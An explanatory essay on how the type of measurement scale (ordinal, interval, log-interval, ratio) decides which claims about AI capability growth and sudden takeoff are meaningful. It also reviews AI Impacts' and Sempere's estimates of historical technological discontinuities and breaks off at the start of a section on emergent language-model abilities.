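# Which capability measures can register a sudden AI takeoff

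## Measurement scales and the claims each one supports

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is a rapid rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about whether the rise would last months or decades, and whether it would continue earlier trends or break with them. Some writers define the speed of a takeoff by economic growth or the dates of milestones, which don't require a measure of ability. But most of the evidence that people exchange from month to month is a graph of some measure of ability over time, and the shape of that graph depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Suppose the best AI system scores 10 on a test in one year, then 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. One analyst plots the scores and gets a curve that rises faster each year, because the yearly gains double. Another plots the logarithms of the same scores, gets a straight line and sees steady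 progress. They agree on the scores but disagree about which scale, if either, marks off ability in equal steps.

Such disagreements are much older than AI, and measurement theory developed largely to deal with them. It separates the facts in a set of numbers from the conventions used to assign those numbers.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens and grew out of a dispute about measuring loudness. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone could measure a sensation, and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, attributed the disagreement to the word "measurement", which covers several different activities. He proposed to distinguish them by asking how the numbers can be transformed and still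 serve every purpose they served before. Later writers call such transformations admissible.

His stock example of an ordinal scale, one whose numbers record only order, is the hardness of minerals. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. A geologist could replace the numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 50, 51 and lose no information, because the scratch test doesn't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. Any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers is admissible.

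Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is measured on an interval scale. The two scales have different zeros and different degree sizes, so converting between them takes an equation of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Equal differences remain equal after conversion. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and so are the corresponding steps in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Length is measured on a ratio scale because it has a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

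Stevens later added a log-interval scale, whose positive numbers are fixed up to a multiplier and a power, x′ = sx^r. For example, if one person measures three squares by side length and gets 1, 2 and 4, another who measures them by area gets 1, 4 and 16. The ratio between successive squares is 2 on the first list and 4 on the second, but it is constant within each list. In 1959 Stevens still thought nobody had ever used this scale. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, answer that classical physics is full of log-interval scales, which physicists treat as ratio scales once they have chosen an exponent.

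*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a numerical claim as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales involved. Suppes had already put this idea forward in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, claims about ratios of differences are meaningful, but claims about ratios of readings are not. If the maximum temperature was 100 °F yesterday and is 110 °F today, today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit (110/100) but 1.15 times yesterday's in Celsius (43.3/37.8). If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 of the second on both scales (19/20 in Fahrenheit and 10.56/11.11 in Celsius).

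"Meaningful" is a technical word here. A meaningful claim can be false, and a claim that fails the test can still be understandable. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, give the example that diamond is a hundred times harder than gold, which may be true on one standard hardness scale and is false on another. The definition applies to whole statements, not to individual arithmetic operations. Suppes and Zinnes point out that one cannot meaningfully claim, on an interval scale, that the temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third. Yet the claim that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful, even though computing the averages involves addition.

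For a measure that rises over time, the definition sorts claims about progress as follows.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | Claims about a rise that keep their truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | which of two systems is higher; how long the rise between two given levels took |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature | the ordinal claims, plus whether the rise sped up and by what factor its slope changed |
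| Log-interval | x → sx^r, with s, r > 0 | size of squares, by side or by area | the ordinal claims, plus whether the growth rate rose and by what factor |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length | all of the above, plus the growth rate itself and the doubling time |

### Getting an interval scale from order alone

Going from order to quantity is straightforward for length. Luce and Suppes (2002), in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe laying copies of one rod end to end, counting how many match a longer rod, and assigning numbers so that the number for a joined pair is the sum of the numbers for its parts. The centimetre marks on a ruler are such a sequence of copies. A pan balance allows the same procedure for mass. Nobody has found an agreed way to combine minds as rods are combined, and the majority of the British committee concluded from this that fundamental measurement in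 psychology was impossible.

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which allows measurement without an operation for joining objects. It requires an outcome that depends on two factors and can be ranked. When AI systems attempt tasks, for example, the outcome could be the chance of success, with an analyst trusting only the order of these chances. The theory gives conditions under which each system and each task can be assigned a number so that the sums of the system and task numbers reproduce the whole order.

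An analyst can compare two steps in capability by the increase in task difficulty that each one offsets. Suppose system B does exactly as well on a harder task Y as system A does on an easier task X. The step from A to B then offsets the increase in difficulty from X to Y. If system D also does exactly as well on Y as system C does on X, the step from C to D offsets the same increase. The two steps are therefore equal in size, and the analyst has found this using only judgments of "equal" and "greater".

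The theory can be tested because data can violate its conditions. One condition is independence, which means that if A does better than B on one task, A must not do worse than B on another. Another is double cancellation. Write (A, X) for the chance that system A succeeds at task X. If (A, Y) is at least as high as (B, X), and (B, Z) is at least as high as (C, Y), then (A, Z) must be at least as high as (C, X), because adding the two inequalities cancels everything that appears on both sides. There are also technical conditions, roughly that there are enough systems and tasks to find exact matches and that no step is infinitely larger than another. When all the conditions hold, the numbers are fixed up to a choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius. The standard reference for the proofs is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky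 published in 1971.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. For example, independence fails when one system is better than another at programming but worse at law. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting from the relation "is at least as capable as" and asking which axioms it satisfies. Perrier also warns that there can be little basis for even ordering AI systems on such attributes, so even an ordinal scale of general ability has to be established.

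The zero-and-unit result depends on a rich supply of systems and tasks, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* treats the uniqueness of the numbers as a separate problem when the sets are finite. In a related example from Suppes and Zinnes, three objects have the values 1, 1.5 and 3, and the only data are the order of the differences between them. If the first two values are held fixed, the third can be any number above 2. With 20 or more objects, reasonably spread out, the same kind of data determines the values closely.

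### Objections to scale types

Stevens concluded from his classification that the scale type of data limits which statistics one may apply to them. Under a strict reading, nobody should average ordinal scores. He immediately granted that averaging them often gives useful results, but textbooks adopted the strict version and statisticians attacked it.

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a story in Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The numbers are labels, which Stevens ranked below even an ordinal scale. The freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician averages them anyway and gets 50.3. The whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, so the average of 1,600 draws should typically differ from 54.3 by only about 0.4. The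 shortfall of 4 is ten times that, so somebody has very probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that one cannot add labels, but he then draws a billion samples and finds only two with averages that far from 54.3. On this view, arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) reply convincingly in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the identity of the players. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but their average lies on an interval scale when it is used as evidence of how far the machine is biased toward low numbers, so the calculation follows Stevens's rule after all. The rule still holds, but it has to be applied to the property a claim is about, because a column of figures has no scale type by itself.

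Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reach much the same conclusion as opponents of Stevens. In their example, raffle tickets at a reception are numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 wins. One guest uses the number as a label when she compares it with her own ticket, then as a count when she looks around and doubts that 126 people have come. A guest with ticket 56 uses it as an ordinal value when he sees that he arrived too early to win. If he had known how regularly people arrived, he could have used the 70-ticket gap to estimate how much later he should have come. Velleman and Wilkinson also note that percentages, which are bounded at both ends, fit none of Stevens's types. They repeat Norman Anderson's observation that measuring a process by its duration or by its velocity gives different statistical results, though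 both scales are valid. This last point applies to measuring the speed of progress. If a job that took 8 hours comes to take 4, then 2, then 1, the hours saved shrink from 4 to 2 to 1, but the number of such jobs that fit into a day rises from 3 to 6 to 12 to 24, so the gains grow.

Velleman and Wilkinson still use scale types, but as a check after the analyst has reached a conclusion: is it reasonable to expect the data to have the scale that the conclusion requires? This order is sensible for claims about takeoff. The analyst can start with the claim, find the weakest scale on which it is meaningful, and then check whether the measure provides that scale.

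The most practical objection to strict rules about measurement scales comes from Tukey. Real instruments have calibration errors that vary along their range, so a strict judge would reclassify almost every interval scale as ordinal and throw away most of its information. Tukey was right about thermometers, but his argument relies on the errors being small compared with the differences of interest. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic reading of the same AI scores changes the shape of the whole curve, far more than a small calibration error would.

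Dzhafarov's *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* raises a more logical objection. Any unambiguous claim that fails the invariance test can be made to pass by stating the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "The ratio of the two temperatures in Fahrenheit is 1.10" is definite. Suppes and Zinnes had conceded this, remarking that such a statement describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Likewise, "the percentage score accelerated" is true or false, but a reader who wants to know about ability still needs a reason to care about percentages in particular.

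The psychologist Joel Michell criticizes psychometrics (the science of mental tests) for assuming that attributes such as intelligence have the structure of a quantity. He argues that whether they do is an empirical question. The statistical models behind modern test scores, known as item response theory, assume that people can be placed on a number line. The data determine each person's position on the line but are not used to test whether the line exists. Pedersen and colleagues also place the burden of proof on those who claim to measure a quantity, and add that successful prediction does not meet it. For example, the number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis rather well, because it correlates with age, but it is not a measure of health.

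Defenders of psychological measurement have two replies. Luce and Suppes grant that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but they hold that sound psychological measurement is still possible. Conjoint measurement supplies the tests that Michell asks for. These tests were long hard to use because a single stray observation would have counted as a failure, but Pedersen and colleagues report that newer statistical methods allow for error. They also cite signal detection theory, a model of how people tell signals from noise, whose quantities have become accepted because they predict judgments across many kinds of task. The second reply, which Stevens gave and Tukey sharpened, is the pragmatic one that approximate scales have often been fruitful.

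Both replies seem right that researchers can establish that an attribute is quantitative, but each attribute takes separate work. The replies don't justify treating general AI ability as quantitative, because nobody has yet done that work for it.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

AI tests mostly report the share of tasks that a system gets right, and there is more than one natural way to express a chance of success. If the chance is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A chance of 75% means odds of 3, or three successes for every failure. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. To get back from log-odds x to a chance one uses the logistic curve,

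p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p). Near 50%, a small gain in log-odds adds a quarter of that amount to p. Near 99% it adds about a hundredth.

Consider a system whose odds of success triple every year.

| Year | Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 25% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
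| 3 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 6 | 96.4% | 27 | 3.30 |

Progress is steady in log-odds and accelerates throughout in odds. In percentages, it accelerates at first, with gains of 15 and then 25 points, and later slows down, with gains of 15 and 6.4. A plot of the percentages for years 1 to 3 would suggest a takeoff, while one for years 4 to 6 would suggest that AI progress is stalling. Yet each of the three columns can be computed from either of the others.

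### What a change of scale leaves standing

These examples are instances of a general formula. Let c(t) be the score at time t, and let f be a smooth, strictly increasing function that replaces each score by another number. By the chain rule the new slope is f′(c)c′. Since f′ is positive, a rising series stays a rising series. Differentiating again gives

(f∘c)″ = f″(c)c′² + f′(c)c″.

The second term has the same sign as the original acceleration c″. The first term depends on the curvature of f, and if f bends downward strongly enough, it outweighs the second. Yearly scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 accelerate. Their base-10 logarithms are 1, 1.30, 1.60 and 1.90, which rise steadily. The logarithms of those logarithms are 0, 0.114, 0.205 and 0.279, which rise by smaller steps each year. All three lists put the four years in the same order, so they are equally good on an ordinal scale, and the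 question of whether progress sped up has no answer. On an interval scale, f can only have the form ax + b, so f″ is zero, the first term vanishes, and the sign of the acceleration stays the same.

A trend break, meaning a lasting change in slope, is slightly more robust to rescaling. If the slope changes abruptly on one date, the series is at almost the same level, c, just before and just after it. A smooth rescaling f therefore multiplies both slopes by the same number, f′(c), and the corner in the graph remains. But an ordinal scale also allows rescalings that have corners, and one with a suitable corner at c can remove the corner in the data. Analysts also usually estimate slopes over months or years, during which the series passes through many levels. This weakens the protection, because even a smooth rescaling can then change the two estimated slopes by different factors.

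On an ordinal scale, the shape of a single rising curve is no evidence about takeoff. Any series that rises continuously and without pauses can be turned into a straight line by replacing each score with the date on which the series reached it. This relabelling preserves the order of the scores, because higher scores came later, and the new series rises by exactly one unit per unit of time. For the scores above, the relabelling is a logarithm to base 2. A further rescaling can produce any other rising shape, including a curve that explodes or one that levels off.

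When two or more curves share a scale, one rescaling has to straighten all of them, which is not always possible. Suppose series 1 rises by 1 point a month up to a score of 50 and by 2 points a month after that. Halving all distances above 50 straightens it. Series 2 also goes from 1 point a month to 2, but it does so at a score of 30 and keeps the faster rate past 50. The same rescaling leaves its bend at 30 and adds a new one at 50, where its slope drops from 2 to 1. In general, a rescaling f can make both series straight over the levels they share only if c₂(t) = c₁(αt + β) for some constants α and β, meaning that the second series is the first shifted in time and perhaps run at a different constant speed.

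If several series bend at the same level on different dates, the scale is a plausible cause. The test may, for instance, have too few questions of some difficulty. But relabelling the axis cannot explain bends that occur on the same date at different levels, when each series also passes through the levels where the others bend. Something changed on that date, though it may have been how people test AI systems.

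Passage time, the time a series takes to move between two fixed levels, also stays the same under any increasing rescaling. Rescaling relabels the levels, but the series still reaches them on the same days. It helps to define the levels concretely, such as by matching a particular older system. Suppose the best AI systems took 24 months to get from one such level to another, and the best systems small enough to run on a laptop later took 12 months to get between the same two levels. The claim that the small systems took half the time is meaningful even on an ordinal scale.

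The limitation is that both times must refer to the same stretch of the scale. A frontier series, which records the best score reached by any system up to each date, passes each level only once. If it took 24 months to cover one stretch and 12 to cover the next, both figures are valid, but concluding that progress doubled in speed relies on an implicit interval claim that the two stretches are equally long.

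A jump is a move between two levels that skips the levels in between. Suppose the frontier rises through every score below 40 and then continues from 60. Any continuous increasing rescaling of the whole axis maps 40 and 60 to two different numbers, and the series still skips the values between them. A true jump therefore remains a jump, but rescaling can make the gap arbitrarily narrow or wide.

Yet someone who knows only the order of the systems observed so far cannot detect the jump. Subtracting 20 from every score of 60 or more keeps the systems in the same order but removes the gap between 40 and 60. This is legitimate if and only if no system could ever score in that range. One might, if the tasks that only the new system can do vary in difficulty, or if somebody could train a smaller version of the new system that would land in the middle. Claiming that a gap exists is therefore a claim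 about possible tasks and systems, and it requires evidence about them. This evidence is especially important for real series because they consist of separate releases, and every release skips some possible intermediate systems.

People often want to say by what factor the pace changed. They can compare slopes or growth rates. On an interval scale, the transformation x → ax + b multiplies every slope by a, so the ratio of two slopes stays the same. A general increasing rescaling f multiplies each slope by its own factor, f′(c), so the ratio can become any positive number. The growth rate, c′/c, is the slope of the logarithm of c. The transformation x → sx^r multiplies every growth rate by r, so the ratio of two growth rates also stays the same. If a quantity used to double every eight months and now doubles every four, its square used to quadruple every eight months and now quadruples every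 four, so both growth rates have doubled. Adding 100 to every value would change that ratio, so a growth-rate claim needs a log-interval scale rather than an ordinary interval scale.

A ratio scale supports comparisons of both yearly gains and growth rates, and the two can disagree. If yearly scores are 10, 20, 40 and 80, the gain doubles each year while the growth rate stays at 100%. The claim "progress is now twice as fast" is therefore ambiguous even when the measurements are accurate, and whoever makes it has to specify which of the two they mean.

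### Linear and logarithmic axes

Stevens held that one may properly take logarithms only of ratio-scale numbers, and temperature shows why he was at least partly right. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 °C, taken at equal intervals, form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The same readings in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104. Their successive ratios are 1.36 and 1.53, so they curve upward on a logarithmic axis. Whether the rise looks exponential therefore depends on the temperature scale. This cannot happen with a ratio scale, because changing the unit multiplies every value by a constant. That adds a constant to the logarithms, which moves the curve up or down without changing its shape.

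Suppes and Zinnes refine the point with two equations. If x and y are both on ratio scales, y = α log x is not meaningful, because changing the unit of x adds a term that no new value of α can offset. If x is on a ratio scale and y is defined only up to an added constant, y = log x + α is meaningful, because a new value of α can offset the added term. Logarithms of ratio-scale numbers are therefore acceptable as long as no conclusion depends on where their zero lies.

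For quantities such as money or the number of calculations used in training, a logarithmic axis is mainly a convenience. It fits a wide range onto one page and turns growth at a constant percentage rate into a straight line. A linear plot of the same data contains the same information about growth rates, but it is harder to see.

Choosing between a linear and a logarithmic axis makes a claim about the world when vertical distance is meant to represent an amount of ability. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 10 to 20 is as large an improvement as the step from 40 to 80. On a linear axis, the later step is four times as large. These claims are incompatible, and a straighter line on one axis is not evidence for either, because some axis will straighten any single curve. Deciding between them would require evidence from outside the graph, such as a conjoint trade-off between ability and difficulty,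 or a stable law linking the score to a quantity whose scale is already established.

### From a score to what people care about

Many AI measures have excellent scale properties of their own. The share of questions answered correctly, for example, has a true zero, and 40% is twice 20%. Concluding that a system scoring 40% is twice as able as one scoring 20% requires two further inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures, and another from that to what people want to know about.

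A hospital's hand-washing audit has the same structure. Observers find that staff wash their hands on 90% of the required occasions on one ward and 45% on another, so the first ward's staff washed twice as often when observed. Applying this result to patient safety takes two inferences. The first is from observed hygiene to ordinary hygiene, which may differ when no auditor is present, and the second is from ordinary hygiene to patient safety. The audit does not show that patients on the first ward are exactly twice as safe, but it is reasonable to think that the ward is cleaner and probably safer. Both inferences preserve the order of the wards as long as each relationship is positive and not too noisy. Preserving differences or ratios would require each relationship to be very nearly a straight line, which for ratios must also pass through zero.

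Pedersen and colleagues describe a case from memory research in which a difference in recall does not establish a difference in memory strength. People study a list of words under a more or less effective regimen and try to recall them after a short or long delay. With the longer delay, the recall rate falls by 0.16 in the well-trained group and by 0.30 in the other. The claim that the recall rate fell faster in the second group is meaningful and true. But if recall depends on an underlying memory strength through an S-shaped curve, memory strength could have fallen by exactly the same amount in both groups, and the difference in recall would come from where each group sits on the curve. Repeating the experiment would reproduce the 0.16 and the 0.30 but would not show whether memory strength fell more in one group than in the other.

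A successful conjoint analysis of AI systems and tasks would yield an interval scale of success at tasks of the kind tested. It would not establish construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the thing people want to know about, because the axioms of measurement do not address that. Someone interested in whether AI can do scientific research would still need to know how research ability varies with success at those tasks. Research ability might hardly change over most of the scale and then change a lot near the top.

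Unless there is evidence about the shape of both links, a ratio scale of test performance is only an ordinal measure of capability, so a doubled score doesn't show that capability has doubled. Passage times can still apply to capability, and so can a bend that appears on the same date at different levels. All of these uses depend on higher scores going with higher ability. A system that was trained on the test questions can outscore a more capable one that was not, which makes even the order wrong.

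## Sizing jumps in the history of technology

Most measures in the history of technology don't have the scale problems of AI test scores. The weight of a ship, the height of a building and the speed of an ocean crossing are all on ratio scales. But the estimated size of a jump also depends on how one assumes the past trend would have continued, and a different assumption can change the estimate from centuries of progress to decades.

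The best-known collection of such cases comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues wanted to know whether AI is likely to improve abruptly on its way to human-level ability. They thought an abrupt arrival would be more likely to surprise people and cause large shifts in power. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), they explain their plan to find out how common abrupt progress is in other technologies, use that as a starting estimate for AI, and then adjust it for evidence about AI in particular.

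### Years of progress at the old rate

The investigators gathered around ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt-looking graphs, and offered bounties ($50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, favouring trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

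Every new record skips some levels, so jumps have to be judged by their size. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures size in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and last stood at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead of schedule. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a jump.

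The investigators recorded every jump of at least ten years, which they called a "discontinuity", and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to stand out, and if so called the jump robust. The investigators found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of those jumps, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, because one event can set records on several measures.

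*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, the most extreme of which is the arrival of nuclear weapons. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. Over about a thousand years this rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it jumped to about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts that jump around 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Another of the ten is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, when the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message across. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message. The cable failed within weeks, and its replacement in 1866 was a further jump of 1,335 years.

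### Straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas

All of these sizes depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. For example, a quantity might rise from 50 to 100 in ten years and then leap to 1,600. If the old trend was a straight line, it was adding 5 units a year, and the leap of 1,500 units equals 300 years of progress at the old rate. If the old trend was exponential, the quantity was doubling every ten years, and the same leap is four doublings, or 40 years of progress. Two data points aren't enough to tell which trend is right.

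In general, if a record rises from x₁ to x₂, the size of the jump is

(x₂ − x₁)/r − elapsed years, for a straight line rising by r a year, or

log(x₂/x₁)/g − elapsed years, for an exponential whose logarithm rises by g a year.

Changing the unit, for example from metres to feet, doesn't affect (x₂ − x₁)/r or x₂/x₁, because it multiplies x₁, x₂ and r by the same number.

Taking logarithms also leaves the size of the jump in years unchanged, as long as the analyst converts the old trend too. The base-2 logarithms of 50, 100 and 1,600 are 5.64, 6.64 and 10.64. On this axis the straight-line trend becomes a curve that flattens out, and it still takes 300 years to reach the new level. But if the analyst fits a new straight line to the logarithms, that line represents an exponential trend. It rises by 1 per decade, which makes the jump 40 years.

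For a rising quantity, an exponential trend always gives a smaller jump than a straight line, because it climbs above the line. For a falling quantity, it gives a larger jump, because it flattens out while the line keeps dropping. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere, who studied some of the same questions independently, used both trends to size jumps in the record time for travelling around the world.

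| Year | What set the record | Years ahead, straight line in time | Years ahead, straight line in log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | followers of the first two explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight, the first by a human in space, simply continues the trend in one column but is a jump of nearly three decades in the other. The logarithmic column is easier to believe here because, as Sempere points out, a straight line eventually predicts negative travel times. Sempere also warns that the data are only good from 1870 on.

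AI Impacts chose between linear and exponential trends by eye, with some rules of thumb. It treated trends that didn't curve upward as linear, favored an exponential in ambiguous cases, and considered other curves only when a trend very clearly fit neither. It reassessed the trend at each new data point, and usually started a new, faster trend after two surprisingly fast records in a row. Favoring exponentials makes the measured jumps in rising quantities smaller, so AI Impacts' list is cautious in that respect.

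The count of jumps still depends a good deal on judgements about the shape of each trend. Grace reports that the investigators treated ten trends as linear at some times and exponential at others, and that all ten contained jumps. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. This could be because real jumps make a trend change shape, or because neither form fitted those ten trends well and the poor fit produced spurious jumps.

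The nuclear bomb's jump in explosive power equals more than a hundred years of earlier progress under any reasonable choice of trend curve, though its exact size is very uncertain. On Grace's rounded figures, explosive power had been doubling every 500 years, and the bomb added about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If the earlier trend is treated as a straight line instead, the same jump equals about three million years.

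The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858, is a much less secure case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses British navy ships as a stand-in because no long record exists for the largest ships of all kinds. It puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity. But the navy's tonnages better fit a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date, here about 1869. That curve reaches every ship size within 11 years of the launch, so the *Great Eastern* could be at most 11 years early. The navy ships show eleven jumps in tonnage on the usual linear and exponential trends, but none of more than ten years on the hyperbola.

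The hyperbola's good fit is weak evidence that it was the right trend. The investigators arrived at it by noticing that one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in a roughly straight line, and some transformation of the axis will straighten any single series. The hyperbola also failed its first test, since it predicted that ships would become arbitrarily large in 1869 and they did not. The exponential did badly as well. It put the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the trend, but other ships overtook it in length in 1899, in gross tonnage (a later measure of size) in 1901 and in passenger capacity in 1913, which is 41 to 55 years after its launch.

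Another attractive way to size a jump is to count the years until others catch up, as Sempere does for the length of the *Great Eastern*. This count requires no fitted trend and, like a passage time, doesn't change under any increasing rescaling of the measure. But it can't be known until others catch up, which for the *Great Eastern* didn't happen until 1899.

### Which attribute to measure

The size of a jump also depends on which measure an analyst plots. Suppose the fastest ferry on a route travels at 20 knots, its speed has been rising by 0.2 knots a year, and a ticket costs $100. A new craft then travels at 80 knots and charges $400. It is 300 years ahead of the linear trend in speed but much worse on price, while the price per knot stays at $5.

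Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but cost estimates from AI Impacts show no sign of a jump in power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, and the same explosive energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. The comparison is rough and favors the older explosives, because it counts only the cost of their explosive material.

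The telegraph result depends on message length. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so by Grace's estimate a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) instead multiplies the information a link can carry per second by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since added a note that the page contains uncorrected errors, though probably none that would change this conclusion.

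Some measures jump because a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts at all. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete with ships on this route until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and by then aircraft were much faster than ships. The record for speed across the Atlantic therefore jumped by centuries of progress at the previous rate, while the record for aircraft speed shows only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

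Sempere ran into the same difficulty with transistors. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate among AI researchers, he listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible, as a plausible big jump. Another commenter replied that people presumably care about computations per dollar, and that progress on this measure barely changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

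### From past technologies to AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained a large robust jump. This is a poor estimate for technology in general, because the investigators went looking for jumps and paid people to suggest them. They acknowledge this and offer their results only as a loose upper bound. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24% of the technologies) and guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which would be 8% of the technologies.

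An AI Impacts investigator replied that the project had already looked at seven of the technologies that Sempere marked as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. This is somewhat higher than the one third that Sempere assumed. But the investigator suspected that the underlying rate was lower, because the entries on the list vary so much in breadth. Robotics contains many technologies and condoms few, and a broad field will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. The base rate therefore depends on what counts as one technology, and no natural unit exists.

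A percentage for each technology covers its whole history, while forecasting takeoff requires the chance of a jump around the time AI reaches human-level ability. Commenters on the debate accepted 24% as reasonable for a field's entire history but argued that the relevant number for AI is much lower. Sempere instead adjusted upward, putting the chance of a large robust jump in AI at about 30%, or perhaps 2% a year, while admitting that the adjustment wasn't principled.

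AI Impacts examined two trends in AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for labelling images, did not produce one either. The AlexNet result was the same on all three scales tested (the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse), but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data to define a trend.

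A ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves this fast. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret project spending about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI training was then growing, that ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have counted it, although it could well have been the most important event in the history of the field.

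The dispute over what to plot matters even more for AI, because people have not agreed on how to measure its ability. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes a debate about this between the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, and Paul Christiano, who leans toward a gradual one. Yudkowsky argues that progress often looks gradual only in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph. Christiano replies that abrupt changes are common in attributes nobody is trying to improve, but that AI companies will be trying hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly.

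AI Impacts' data fit Christiano's reply fairly well. Product features that were not the product's main point, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all the other measures. But only three of the 38 trends came close to measuring overall value, and Grace notes that these were especially hard to measure, so the investigators could easily have missed jumps in them.

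## Sudden gains on benchmarks as language models grow

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. But scores on some benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. If abilities really arrive this suddenly, a somewhat larger model could have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the models' abilities actually jump or the sudden gains result from how people score them.

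### Abilities that small models lack

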